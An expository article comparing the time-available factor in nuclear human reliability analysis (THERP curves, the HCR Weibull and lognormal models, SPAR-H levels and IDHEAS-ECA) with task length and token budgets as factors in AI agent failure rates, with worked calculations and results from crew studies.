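# Task length and reasoning budget as AI counterparts of the time-available factor in human reliability analysis

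## The terms of human reliability analysis and of AI agents

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to fail at tasks that a system's safety depends on. Most of it developed around nuclear power plants, where operators may have to diagnose a fault and act on it before the reactor core overheats. The estimates depend heavily on how much time the operators have. For example, a crew with forty minutes for a ten-minute job gets a lower estimated chance of failure than a crew with twelve minutes.

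AI agents are programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. They fail more often on longer tasks, and they often do better with more computation for reasoning. Both patterns resemble the effect of available time on human reliability. This resemblance could help people estimate how often an agent will fail, but it could also mislead them, because a long task is not the same as a short deadline. Distinguishing the two requires terms from both fields.

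### What a plant risk model needs to know about people

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) first developed probabilistic risk assessments of nuclear plants in the 1970s. Such an assessment estimates what can go wrong at a plant, how often, and with what consequences. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, dated January 2024, describes the procedure. Analysts pick the outcome they want to prevent, which for a power plant is mainly damage to the fuel in the reactor core. They list the initiating events that could lead to that outcome, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water, and estimate how often each one happens. Then they work out which combinations of further failures would turn the initiating event into core damage, calculate how likely each combination is, and add up the likelihoods of those with the same outcome.

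An event tree is a diagram that starts from one initiating event and branches on whether each safeguard works, such as whether the pump starts or the crew acts. Each path through the tree is an accident sequence.

In an invented example, a pipe breaks once in a thousand years of reactor operation, and the automatic cooling pump fails to start one time in a hundred. When the pump fails, the crew has to start a backup by hand, and they fail one time in ten. The path on which all three failures occur then has a frequency of 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.000001 per year, or once in a million years. A crew that failed only one time in a hundred would make that path ten times rarer, as would a pump that failed a tenth as often. Without a number for the crew, the analyst can't calculate the path's frequency or include it in the sum.

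The number for the pump can come from failure records. Where records are missing, the analyst should calculate it with a fault tree, according to a University of Idaho course text. A fault tree is a diagram that shows how failures of a system's parts combine to make the system fail. People can't be divided into parts as neatly, so HRA supplies the numbers for the branches that involve them. Teaching slides from the NRC divide this work into three phases: identifying the likely errors, modeling them within the overall risk model, and quantifying them.

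### Human failure events, error probabilities and the factors that shift them

Analysts put human failure events on the tree. The NRC's *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) defines a human failure event as a basic event (one that the model does not break down further) in which a component, system or function fails or is unavailable because people did nothing or did the wrong thing. It can be an error of omission, such as leaving a valve shut that should be open, or an error of commission, such as switching off a pump that should be running. One human failure event usually covers several smaller tasks, such as noticing an alarm, finding the right procedure and turning the switch. A slip that someone corrects in time does not count as a human failure event.

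The NRC also excludes malevolent behaviour, such as an operator deliberately damaging the plant, from its definition of human error. An equivalent rule for AI would exclude deliberate sabotage by an agent and count only its failures at work it was attempting.

The human error probability (HEP) is the probability that a person or crew fails a defined task when the situation calls for it. In its simplest form, it is the number of errors divided by the number of tries, so three failures in 300 simulator sessions would give 0.01. Real emergencies are rare, however, and many of the events that matter most have no long record of tries. The NRC definition of HRA therefore lets analysts estimate with data, models or expert judgement. *A Comprehensive Review of Human Error in Risk-Informed Decision Making* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists scarce high-quality data and reliance on expert judgement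 among the field's persistent limitations.

Many methods deal with the shortage by starting from a standard, or nominal, error probability and adjusting it. A performance-shaping factor is a condition, such as time, stress or training, that raises or lowers an error probability, often through a multiplier. With a nominal probability of 0.01 and a multiplier of 10 for poor conditions, the adjusted probability is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1. SPAR-H, which the NRC published in 2005, works this way. Under the NRC's guidance, the analyst decides whether the human failure event involves diagnosis, action or both, rates the performance-shaping factors, and calculates the adjusted probability. The analyst then checks for dependence between events and compares the probability with a minimum value.

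Other methods use different names for the same idea. IDHEAS-ECA, also from the NRC, uses the term "performance-influencing factors" and divides a human action into detection, understanding, decision-making, action execution and coordination between teams.

The multipliers are less reliable than the arithmetic suggests. Groth (2009), in *A Data-Informed Model of Performance Shaping Factors*, reported that methods use from a few factors to more than 50, that the factors overlap in almost every set, and that few methods offer a way to account for the overlap. A short deadline, for example, also causes stress, so an analyst who applies one multiplier for the deadline and another for the stress may be counting the same effect twice.

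HRA's treatment of time starts from the time available, which is the interval between when a response is called for and when it is too late. Whether that interval counts as long or short depends on the time required, which is how long the crew needs to complete the response and varies from one occasion to the next. Some methods turn a comparison of the two into a multiplier. Others use a time-reliability curve, which gives the probability that no correct response has come by a given time.

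### Language models, agents and success rates

A language model is an AI system that generates text. Developers train it on very large amounts of existing text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The pick usually involves some chance, so the same question can get different answers.

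Before they answer, many current models generate a reasoning trace, a stretch of tokens in which the model works on the problem, perhaps trying one approach, checking it and going back. Every token takes computation to produce, so a longer trace means more computation on the same question. Whoever runs the model can limit the trace's length.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop and can use tools. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) contrasts agents, which take actions, call tools and use the results to decide on the next action, with a model that answers once from a fixed input. An agent repairing a program might open a file, edit it, run the tests, get an error message and edit again. One complete attempt of this kind is a run.

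To measure a success rate, researchers give the agent the same task several times and score each run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score a success as 1 and a failure as 0 and average the scores over K runs. One minus that average is the share of runs that failed, the same ratio of errors to tries that the NRC uses for people. Both ratios are unreliable when there are few tries. An agent that fails one run in four on average will still complete ten runs without a failure about 6% of the time. But repeating an agent's run costs little compared with putting another crew through a simulator, and the software can start every run from an identical state.

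A human error probability belongs to one defined task, so its nearest counterpart for an AI agent is the failure rate on a single task over repeated runs. Published success rates are mostly averages over a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, and can be a poor substitute. For example, two agents can each succeed in half of their runs on a ten-task benchmark, even if one always succeeds on five tasks and always fails on the other five, while the other has an even chance on every task. Rabanser and colleagues distinguish such agents with a consistency measure, the average over tasks of (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on one task. It equals 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

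An average has a definite meaning if the mix of tasks is stated. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's failure probability as its chance of failing one task drawn at random from a specified mix, conditional on what counts as failure and how the scoring works. A larger share of hard tasks in the mix raises the failure probability even if the model stays the same.

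Task difficulty can also affect results in a less visible way. Some researchers train software to predict, from a run in progress, whether the agent will fail. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* raises the possibility that such a predictor only identifies tasks on which agents often fail, and does little to detect whether a particular run is going wrong. Comparisons of short and long tasks have the same problem, since the long ones may be harder.

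### Why an analyst would want the comparison

No one can test an agent under every condition in which people will use it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) shows how large the gap between testing and use can be, and how analysts currently estimate risk across it. The estimator assumes that a given benchmark task is the hardest one a language model can solve consistently, then estimates the most plausible probability, with a minimum and a maximum, that a given group of attackers using that model would succeed at a given step of an attack. The instructions also tell the estimator to consider the ratio of this estimate to the baseline. That ratio resembles a multiplier in HRA, except that the estimator has to judge it afresh for every step.

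A performance-shaping factor for AI would be a multiplier measured in earlier experiments. Suppose an agent fails 2% of its runs on some task with a limit of 100,000 tokens, and the firm that runs it wants to cut the limit to 20,000 to save money. If experiments on similar tasks had shown that such a cut multiplies failures by five, the firm could estimate a failure rate of 10% before running any new tests. The factor would thus let the firm adjust a measured failure rate for conditions that nobody had tested. This requires the factor to be about the same for the firm's task as for the tasks in the experiments, which is a strong assumption.

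The time factor in HRA compares the time available with the time required, so an AI counterpart needs measures of both supply and demand. Task length, the time a skilled human needs for a task, measures demand, while a reasoning budget, the limit on tokens, attempts, money or running time that a model may use, measures supply. A limit of 20,000 tokens is ample for a task that takes 2,000 but far too small for one that takes 200,000. Similarly, a task that would take a human a week puts an agent under no time pressure if nobody needs the result until next month. Researchers often summarise agents by a time horizon, the task length at which the fitted success rate equals a stated level such as 50%, and this figure also concerns demand.

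### Earlier attempts to join the two fields

Very little published work applies HRA to AI agents. Most work that combines the two uses AI as a tool for analysing people. *KRAIL* (2024) uses language models to estimate base human error probabilities, on the grounds that the manual method is slow and takes a lot of resources. *TEAM-SimHRA* (2026) simulates human teams with several language models at once. Xiao and colleagues review AI systems that detect operators' errors in real time or estimate the operators' state. Hildebrandt, in *Knowledge Requirements, Agentic Architectures, and Prompt Evolution for LLM-Supported Human Reliability Analysis*, explains this interest by noting that HRA is still time-intensive, dependent on experts, and inconsistent from one analyst to another. The inconsistency is also a reason for caution about applying HRA to AI agents.

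Authors who bring safety engineering to AI tend to take other parts of it. *From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) carries over strategies that need no probabilities, such as building a system stronger than necessary or dividing it into compartments so that damage cannot spread. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) quantifies the ways an agent can fail, but experts assign the values and the model treats several of its terms as independent. The paper lists both limitations as future work, and the second is close to the overlap that Groth found among human factors.

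*Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) combines human and AI error rates in one calculation. If a laboratory researcher catches 80% of hazards and an AI assistant catches 70%, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. If the researcher is on a night shift and catches only 50%, they miss 15%. These figures are illustrative, and the multiplication holds only if the two sets of misses are independent. If the assistant missed every hazard that the researcher missed, the pair would miss 20% in the first case, no better than the researcher alone. Radpour accepts that errors can become correlated when people defer to the AI. Fatigue acts as a performance-shaping factor in this example, but it affects only the researcher, and the AI's catch rate stays at 70%.

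The closest thing to a performance-shaping factor for the agent itself is in the work of Rabanser and colleagues. Drawing on practice in aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, they tested 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had improved reliability only slightly. Their measure of robustness divides an agent's accuracy under a disturbance by its accuracy without it, and caps the result at 1. An agent whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% when its tools malfunction would score 0.75. An HRA analyst would instead compare the failure rates, which rise from 20% to 40%, and get a multiplier of 2. The disturbances they apply are faulty tools, changes in the format of the agent's environment, and reworded instructions, but not tighter limits on time or tokens.

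## How nuclear analysts turn minutes into failure probabilities

In principle, an analyst could draw a time-reliability curve from simulator sessions. Suppose twenty crews face the same simulated fault, and ten start the right response within five minutes and eighteen within ten. The curve shows the share that has not yet responded, so it passes through 50% at five minutes and 10% at ten. If a crew in the plant has ten minutes to start the response, the estimated failure probability is 10%.

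But most failures that matter in a risk assessment are much rarer than that, and twenty crews are too few to measure a probability of one in a thousand. Analysts must estimate the low end of the curve from expert judgement, or fit a formula to the part they can observe and extend it.

### The THERP diagnosis curve

Error probabilities that depend on time are older than nuclear risk assessment. Kelly and Boring (2009), in *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, list a US Air Force technique from 1969. In 1982, Hall, Fragola and Wreathall set out a time-reliability curve for nuclear plants in *Post Event Human Decision Errors*, a report for the NRC. The curve covers the decisions a crew makes once an accident has begun, and it counts only the time left for thinking. If the crew must finish its response within 60 minutes, the instruments show nothing for the first 5, and the valves take 15 minutes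 to operate, the crew has 40 minutes to think.

Swain and Guttmann's Sandia National Labs handbook, *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*, followed in 1983. It contains methods and estimated error probabilities for work that affects a plant's safety equipment. The method is known as THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Analysts look up most THERP probabilities task by task, but they use a curve for diagnosis, which means working out what has gone wrong. The curve has two main versions. Analysts use the screening curve, which is deliberately pessimistic, for a quick first pass to see which human failure events need closer study, and the nominal curve for the closer study.

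| Minutes for diagnosis | Screening curve | Nominal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 60 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1,500 (about a day) | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

Between 10 and 30 minutes, every extra ten minutes cuts the nominal probability by a factor of ten. In *A time-reliability correlation for estimating the diagnosis error probability*, Jung, Kim and Park (2024) point out that analysts still use the curve widely, more than four decades after experts drew it from their own judgement. They propose a new curve for plants with modern control rooms.

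The nominal curve also has wide bounds. At 30 minutes they lie a factor of ten on either side, so an analyst can justify any probability from 0.0001 to 0.01. Analysts choose within this range to account for conditions other than time. *HRA-Methodology Comparison on a Practical, Realistic-NPP Model Implementation* (Kancev and Hausherr, 2025) describes how this is done at the Gösgen-Däniken plant in Switzerland. Analysts there use a lower curve for ordinary diagnoses and the mean value for harder ones, and they never set the diagnosis probability below 0.0001. The lower curve reaches that floor at 40 minutes, so additional time doesn't reduce the estimate further.

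The analyst estimates separately how likely the crew is to fail at diagnosing the problem and how likely it is to make a mistake while carrying out the response, then adds the two probabilities. If they are 0.001 for diagnosis and 0.003 for execution, the total is 0.004. More time for diagnosis would help little in this case, because most of the risk is in the execution.

The curve's obvious weakness is that it ignores how long each event normally takes to diagnose. With twenty minutes available, the failure probability is 0.01 whether the crew normally needs two minutes or fifteen to recognise the fault. Kancev and Hausherr use the curve in their plant model but call it an over-simplification, partly because it doesn't explain why a crew would get the diagnosis wrong.

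### The Human Cognitive Reliability model

In 1984, Hannaman, Spurgin and Lukic developed the Human Cognitive Reliability (HCR) model for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the research body of the US power industry. Instead of using the same scale of minutes for every task, they measured time in multiples of how long the response usually takes. Ten minutes counts as five units for a two-minute response, but as less than one unit for a fifteen-minute response.

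*Handling Uncertainty in Human Cognitive Reliability Method for Safety Assessment* (Su, Gao and colleagues, 2022) sets out the procedure in five steps. The analyst first determines the time available, then decides which type of behaviour the response calls for. Skill-based behaviour is a practised reaction to a familiar signal. Rule-based behaviour means choosing the right written procedure and following it. Knowledge-based behaviour means reasoning from what the operators know about the plant when no procedure fits.

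Next comes the nominal median response time, which is the time by which half of all crews would have responded under standard conditions. It can come from simulator runs, interviews with operators or expert judgement. The fourth step corrects it for the actual conditions:

T = T(nominal) × (1 + K1) × (1 + K2) × (1 + K3)

K1 stands for the operators' experience, K2 for stress and K3 for the quality of the control-room interface. Kancev and Hausherr use a K1 of −0.22 for advanced operators, 0 for good ones and 0.44 for those with too little experience. Their K2 is 0 in normal conditions, 0.28 in a potential emergency and 0.44 in a serious one. Their K3 ranges from −0.22 for an excellent interface to 0.92 for an extremely poor one. Su and colleagues give different values for K1, with −0.15 for an expert and 0.4 for a novice.

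These corrections are performance-shaping factors that change the error probability by lengthening or shortening the median time, rather than by multiplying the probability itself. How much the probability changes therefore depends on how much time the crew has to spare. A delay of a minute or two is serious when the deadline is close but barely matters when it is hours away.

The last step converts time into a probability with a three-parameter Weibull distribution, a formula that engineers often use for times to failure:

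P(t) = exp(−[(t/T − γ)/η]^β)

Here t is the time available and T is the corrected median, so t/T is the time available in multiples of the median. The parameter γ is the shortest possible response time in the same units, so the probability of non-response is 1 for any t below γT. The scale η sets how quickly the curve falls after that point, and the shape β sets how the fall speeds up or slows down. Each type of behaviour has its own set of coefficients.

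Take a response with a median of 5 minutes and 10 minutes available, with all three corrections at zero. The ratio t/T is 2, and the usual coefficients give these results:

| Behaviour | γ | η | β | Probability of no response by 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | 0.7 | 0.407 | 1.2 | 2% |
| Rule-based | 0.6 | 0.601 | 0.9 | 12% |
| Knowledge-based | 0.5 | 0.791 | 0.8 | 19% |

For the rule-based case, (2 − 0.6)/0.601 = 2.33, raising this to the power 0.9 gives 2.14, and exp(−2.14) is about 0.12. Setting the time available equal to the median response time checks the coefficients. All three sets then give 50%, as they should, because by definition half of the crews have responded by then.

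Now suppose the crew has too little experience, so K1 is 0.44. The median rises from 5 minutes to 7.2. The deadline is still ten minutes, so the ratio drops to 1.39 and the rule-based probability rises from 12% to 28%.

### Operator Reliability Experiments and the lognormal version

EPRI then had crews respond to simulated accidents and recorded how long they took. Spurgin and colleagues reported on these Operator Reliability Experiments (ORE) in 1990, and two years later Parry and colleagues published a revised method, HCR/ORE. It still divides by the median but replaces the three Weibull curves with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithms of the response times follow a bell curve. Most crews cluster around the median and a few take much longer, so the distribution has a long tail on the slow side.

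The method needs only two numbers, the median T and the spread σ, which is the standard deviation of the logarithm of the normalised response time. The probability of no response by time t is

P(t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/T)/σ)

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution, available in any statistics table. With a median of 5 minutes, 10 minutes available and an illustrative σ of 0.6, the result is 12%, the same as for rule-based behaviour in the older model. If crews differ less from one another and σ is 0.4, it drops to 4%. The crews in that case are no faster on average. There are just fewer slow ones.

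Analysts can choose σ by the type of behaviour, as before, or by the cue-response structure, which is how the alarms and indications relate in time to the need to act. Kancev and Hausherr used the cue-response structure. For the median, analysts can use plant-specific simulator runs, estimates from the plant's operators, or data from the original experiments if the scenario and plant are similar enough. The corrections for experience, stress and interface still change the median but not the spread. This assumption is debatable, since one would expect inexperienced crews to be more varied as well as slower.

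Others reached the lognormal shape from simulator data at about the same time. *Foundations for a time reliability correlation system to quantify human reliability* (Dougherty and Fragola, 1988) describes a system in which the response time is a median multiplied by a factor for the type of behaviour and another for other influences. A further lognormal factor covers uncertainty about the model itself. Analysts had already used the system in eleven risk assessments.

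In the example above, the lognormal curve with σ = 0.6 and the rule-based Weibull curve agree at 10 minutes. At 40 minutes the lognormal gives about 0.00026 and the Weibull about 0.00007, nearly a fourfold difference. A simulator study would need many thousands of sessions to show which is closer to the truth. The experiments can support a curve near the median, where most response times fall, but the tail still depends on the choice of formula.

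The data behind HCR/ORE are also not public, so outsiders can't check how well the lognormal fits. *Evaluation of New Developments in Cognitive Error Modeling and Quantification* (1996) describes the method as a partial improvement on THERP and the original HCR model, especially in its use of simulator data, but says that methods of this kind still needed work to catch up with research on human cognition.

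Replacing one curve with the other can change a plant's risk estimate considerably. Kancev and Hausherr took 25 operator actions from their plant model and estimated the diagnosis part of each one twice, with THERP's curve and with HCR/ORE, using THERP for the execution both times. Switching to HCR/ORE raised the failure probability of one action with a nominal median of an hour from 0.0045 to 0.053, and lowered another's from 0.014 to 0.0034. The estimated frequency of core damage was about a third lower with HCR/ORE, even though the probabilities of several actions rose several-fold. Two accepted methods can therefore differ by a factor of ten in the probability they derive from the same times. The comparison can't show which estimate is better, because the crews' real failure rates are unknown.

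### What happened when people tested the curves on crews

*A Comparison of Operator Response Times Predicted by the HCR Model* (Dolby, 1990) tested the original HCR model against response times from a full-scale plant simulator. The data supported the basic framework, but the results were very sensitive to the analyst's choice of behaviour type. Dolby also questioned the methods for estimating the median response time, particularly when analysts apply simulator measurements to the real plant.

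The choice of behaviour type affects the failure probability more as the crew gets more time. In the example with twice the median time available, choosing skill-based rather than knowledge-based behaviour changed the answer by a factor of about ten. Su and colleagues describe a case where operators have 79 seconds to shut down a reactor by hand and nominally need 25. With the usual coefficients and no corrections, the skill-based curve gives a failure probability of about 0.02% and the rule-based curve about 2.5%, more than a hundred times higher. When they combined several analysts' opinions on this case, about 85% of the weight went to skill-based behaviour and 14% to rule-based. They blend the coefficients in proportion to such weights, so no one has to pick a single type, but the answer still depends on the analysts' judgement.

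The problem persisted with newer software. For *Evaluation of the Use of Engineering Judgments*, Kohlhepp (2005) surveyed HRA experts and studied EPRI's HRA Calculator, a program meant to help analysts with similar information get consistent results. She found thirteen areas where analysts still have to use judgement, including the behaviour type and the timing.

Two later studies compared HRA predictions with the performance of real crews. In the International HRA Empirical Study, fourteen European crews worked through simulated accidents in Halden, Norway. In the US study, four crews did so on their own plant's training simulator. The international study included THERP and several related methods but did not assess HCR/ORE separately, according to the NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014). The clearest evidence on time curves comes from ASEP, a simplified version of THERP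 that takes its diagnosis probability from a time-reliability curve with a few adjustments. *Challenges in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (Liao, Bone and colleagues, 2012) reviewed ASEP's performance.

One pair of events in the international study is close to a controlled experiment on factors that time curves omit. In both events, a relief valve had stuck partly open, and crews had five minutes to order a second valve closed to block the leak. All seven crews whose indicator correctly showed the relief valve as open met the deadline, while all seven whose indicator showed it as closed failed. A curve based on minutes alone would give both events the same failure probability, which could not fit both results.

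The ASEP team that Liao and colleagues discuss in most detail did not use the curve here. It assumed that crews already following their emergency procedures had nothing left to diagnose, so it counted only execution errors. It predicted a failure probability of 0.025 for the event, but every crew failed. The crews had to keep reassessing the situation as they went through the procedures. This is a problem with treating diagnosis as one block at the start of the task, as well as with how the team applied the method.

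In another scenario, where the team did use the curve, the estimate was too high. The plant had lost the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the reactor, so crews had to cool the core by pumping water in and letting it escape through relief valves. The written criterion for starting was a water level below 12% in two of the three steam generators, but two of the level gauges had stuck slightly above 12%, so the criterion, read literally, was never met. *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) describes two deadlines for this task. Seven of ten crews missed the first because they had not started when the steam generators ran dry, but all seven met the second by starting within the next 25 minutes. The ASEP estimate of the probability of missing the second deadline was 0.312. Liao and colleagues attribute the high estimate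 mainly to a pessimistic assumption about the time available for diagnosis, combined with the curve.

These crews behaved roughly as a time-reliability curve implies, since most missed the early deadline and none missed the later one. Using the curve also seems to have helped the analysts identify what made the scenario difficult. The same team found many more of the real causes of difficulty here than in the earlier scenarios, although by then it had seen its earlier results and may simply have learned from them.

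The time available was also a poor predictor of failure in the US study, where crews had similar time for two tasks but did much better on one. All four crews started emergency cooling within 45 minutes of the reactor shutting down. Three of the four then failed to isolate a leaking steam generator in a window of about 40 minutes, because the water they were pumping into it could hide the leak and the usual radiation signal was missing at first.

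The samples are too small to provide much evidence about the low probabilities in the THERP table. According to *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance*, when no crew fails, the uncertainty range for the error probability spans about three orders of magnitude and excludes only values above roughly 0.1. The deadlines were also sometimes stricter than those in an ordinary risk assessment, and some crews that missed one later completed the task. The studies can show that a prediction of 0.025 is badly wrong when all seven crews fail, but not whether the right value at 30 minutes is 0.001 or 0.01.

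### Failing to respond in time and responding wrongly

A crew can miss a deadline because it is still working out what is wrong. It can also reach a wrong conclusion quickly and act on it. Of these two failures, HCR/ORE covers only the first. Its curve gives the probability of no timely response, and the analyst adds a probability that the crew will make an error in carrying out a correctly chosen response. Kancev and Hausherr note that the method does not explicitly address errors of commission or their effects on the plant. They add that, in practice, this implies diagnosis will always succeed if the crew has enough time.

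THERP's curve is a little broader because it covers any failure to reach a correct diagnosis, including when a crew has settled on the wrong fault when time runs out. But the curve keeps falling as the available time increases, so an analyst who uses it assumes that the crew will eventually notice its mistake. That may be true when the instruments contradict the crew's theory, but it is much less likely when a faulty indicator supports it, as happened to the seven crews with the stuck valve. The curve also leaves out any extra damage the crew does in the meantime by treating the wrong fault.

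Crews misdiagnose events often enough to matter. Jung (2024), in *Investigation of Human Performance in Diagnosing Unexpected Events at Nuclear Power Plants*, analysed 105 simulator records from twelve crews in a plant with a digital control room and found 15 unsafe acts during diagnosis. Eleven were misdiagnoses, in which the crew mistook one event for another or wrongly concluded that several had happened at once. The other four were late diagnoses. A curve fitted to response times alone would have missed most of these unsafe acts. The proportions could differ in a real accident, because instructors stepped in when a crew exceeded the time limit. Jung also does not treat every unsafe act as a failed diagnosis.

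Average diagnosis times ranged from 320 seconds, for a complete loss of feedwater, to 625 seconds, for an event in which the plant's steam system draws too much heat from the reactor. The longer average is hard to reconcile with THERP's nominal curve, under which only one crew in ten would still lack a diagnosis after 600 seconds, because at least one of the four recorded diagnoses of that event must have taken longer than that. But four records are too few to reject the curve, and Jung timed the completion of the diagnostic procedures, so a crew may have recognised the fault earlier. All 15 unsafe acts occurred in the three types of event that included highly complex scenarios, and these types also had the longest average diagnosis times. None occurred in the 21 records of simpler events. Complexity could therefore make crews both slower and more often wrong, without the slowness causing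 the errors.

AI agents can fail in the same two ways. An agent may reach its token limit before it has an answer, which is a failure to respond in time. It may also submit a wrong answer with most of its tokens unused, which HCR/ORE would not count as a non-response. An overall failure rate includes both kinds of failure, so it can't be compared directly with a non-response probability.

Nuclear analysts have other tools for errors that extra time won't fix. EPRI's HRA Calculator, which Kohlhepp studied, offers both HCR/ORE and a decision-tree method from 1992. In the decision-tree method, the analyst starts from the ways a crew could go wrong, such as misreading a gauge or skipping a step in a procedure, and time matters mainly because it gives someone a chance to catch the mistake.

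## Time available compared with time required, and the multipliers built on it

Later methods compare the time available with the time required, which THERP's diagnosis curve does not. In SPAR-H, the analyst assigns the comparison to one of five levels, each with its own multiplier. IDHEAS-ECA treats both times as uncertain and calculates the probability that the time required exceeds the time available.

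### The five SPAR-H levels and where they came from

SPAR-H starts every diagnosis at an error probability of 0.01 and every action at 0.001. The analyst then multiplies that probability by a factor for each of eight conditions, including available time. If the time is inadequate, the analyst skips the multiplication and sets the failure probability to 1.

The method's manual gave no clear account of where the multipliers came from. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, supplied one, matching each level of available time for diagnosis to a point in the THERP handbook:

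| Level | Multiplier | Diagnosis error probability | Matching THERP point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | None (failure is certain) | 1 | 1 minute |
| Barely adequate | 10 | 0.1 | 20 minutes |
| Nominal | 1 | 0.01 | 30 minutes |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.001 | 60 minutes |
| Expansive | 0.01 | 0.0001 | About a day |

These probabilities are the ones on THERP's pessimistic screening curve. At 30 minutes, the probability is ten times the nominal curve's value. Treating 30 minutes as the normal case follows an old rule of thumb about how long operators should have before they must act.

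THERP's points are in minutes, whereas SPAR-H's levels are relative to the time the task requires. For a diagnosis, barely adequate time is about two-thirds of the average time required, and extra time is one to two times the nominal time and more than 30 minutes. Since 20 minutes is two-thirds of 30 and 60 is twice 30, these definitions fit the THERP curve for a diagnosis that normally takes half an hour. Applying the same multipliers to a five-minute diagnosis assumes that the curve shrinks in proportion. Dividing by the median response time in the HCR model involves a similar assumption, but that model was built around the ratio.

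In the 1995 version of SPAR-H, time shared a single factor with complexity, stress and workload, and a crew with more than 30 minutes got no reduction in its error probability. The 1999 revision split that factor into three and added multipliers below 1 for favourable conditions, including extra time. Boring and Blackman describe the favourable multipliers in general as expert extrapolations, kept conservative so that they have little effect. This is hard to reconcile with the multiplier for expansive time, which cuts the error probability a hundredfold, far more than any other favourable condition in the method. SPAR-H also applies the time multipliers to actions, although the THERP points they are based on concern only diagnosis.

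### Choosing a level

*SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) bases the choice of level on the time margin, which is the time available minus the time required. A negative margin means inadequate time, and a margin of zero means barely adequate time. A small positive margin means nominal time, a larger one that is still less than the time required means extra time, and one greater than the time required means expansive time. If a diagnosis requires 20 minutes, a crew with 15 minutes has inadequate time, one with 23 has nominal time, one with 35 has extra time and one with 50 has expansive time.

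The result depends on whether the time required is that of an average operator or a better-than-average one. The guidance suggests starting from the minimum, which is the time a better-than-average operator would need, and adding a margin to get the nominal time. The two-thirds rule uses the average. Suppose an average crew needs 20 minutes and has 15. Under the two-thirds rule, its time is close to barely adequate, which gives an error probability of 0.1. An analyst who mistakenly uses the average as the minimum in the margin scheme gets a negative margin and a failure probability of 1.

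Most human failure events involve both diagnosis and action, so the analyst has to divide the available time between them. Under the guidance, the analyst first sets aside enough time for the action and leaves the rest for diagnosis. With 40 minutes available and an action that nominally takes 12, the crew has 28 minutes to diagnose the fault. That time has to cover reading the instruments, discussing the problem, getting any permissions and making the decision. The guidance allows credit for extra or expansive time only if the analyst has separately estimated how long the diagnosis takes.

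A table of levels also makes the error probability jump at the boundaries between levels. When 20 minutes are required, a crew that has 39 minutes gets a diagnosis error probability of 0.001, and a crew that has 41 gets 0.0001. Analysts can't estimate an accident's timing well enough to justify a tenfold difference over two minutes. Whaley and colleagues warn against this kind of precision and say that analysts can't draw firm lines between nominal, extra and expansive time.

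### Comparing two distributions

The alternative to a table is to calculate the chance of running out of time directly. In the NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, this chance is

Pt = P(time required > time available) = ∫ [1 − F(t)] f(t) dt

Here F(t) is the probability that the crew has finished by time t, and f(t) is the probability density of the time available. For each possible deadline, the formula weights the probability that the crew is still working by how likely that deadline is.

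A second term, Pc, is the probability that the crew fails through an error, such as missing a signal or choosing the wrong plan, although it had enough time. The human error probability combines the two:

P = 1 − (1 − Pc)(1 − Pt)

The crew succeeds only if it finishes in time and also avoids such an error.

Suppose the time required has a mean of 20 minutes and the time available has a mean of 30, each with a standard deviation of 5. If both are normally distributed and independent, the margin (time available minus time required) has a mean of 10 minutes and a standard deviation of √(5² + 5²) = 7.07. Time runs out when the margin falls below zero, which is 10/7.07 = 1.41 standard deviations below its mean. This happens about 8% of the time. With a Pc of 1%, the total error probability is 1 − 0.99 × 0.92, or about 9%.

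If all the time were for diagnosis, SPAR-H, by contrast, would count a 10-minute margin on a 20-minute task as extra time, with an error probability of 0.001. Under a strict reading of the 30-minute criterion, it would count as nominal time, with an error probability of 0.01. The SPAR-H levels also do not depend on spread. If both standard deviations were 2 minutes instead of 5, Pt would drop from 8% to about 0.02%, but the SPAR-H level would stay the same.

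Analysts often take a single deadline from a computer simulation of the plant, so they can easily overlook the spread of the time available. The deadline varies with the state of the plant, and a crew that is slow at one action has less time for the next. Fixing the time available at 30 minutes in the example above would lower Pt from 8% to about 2%. The NRC warns that using a single value makes Pt too low. In the NRC's example, the time required has a median of 20 minutes and a 95th percentile of 24, and the time available has a median of 30 and a 95th percentile of 35.

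| Distribution of the time available | Pt |
|---|---|
| Lognormal | 0.0029 |
| Gamma | 0.0029 |
| Normal | 0.0059 |
| Weibull | 0.025 |
| Fixed at 30 minutes | 0.00013 |

All but the last row use the same median and 95th percentile for the time available, yet the results range from 0.0029 to 0.025. The Weibull gives the highest value because it makes unusually early deadlines more likely. As with the older time-reliability curves, the result depends on the tail of the distribution, which analysts can rarely observe. The NRC suggests using the lognormal as the base case for the time available and trying the other distributions too, because it says there is too little information to recommend any particular shape.

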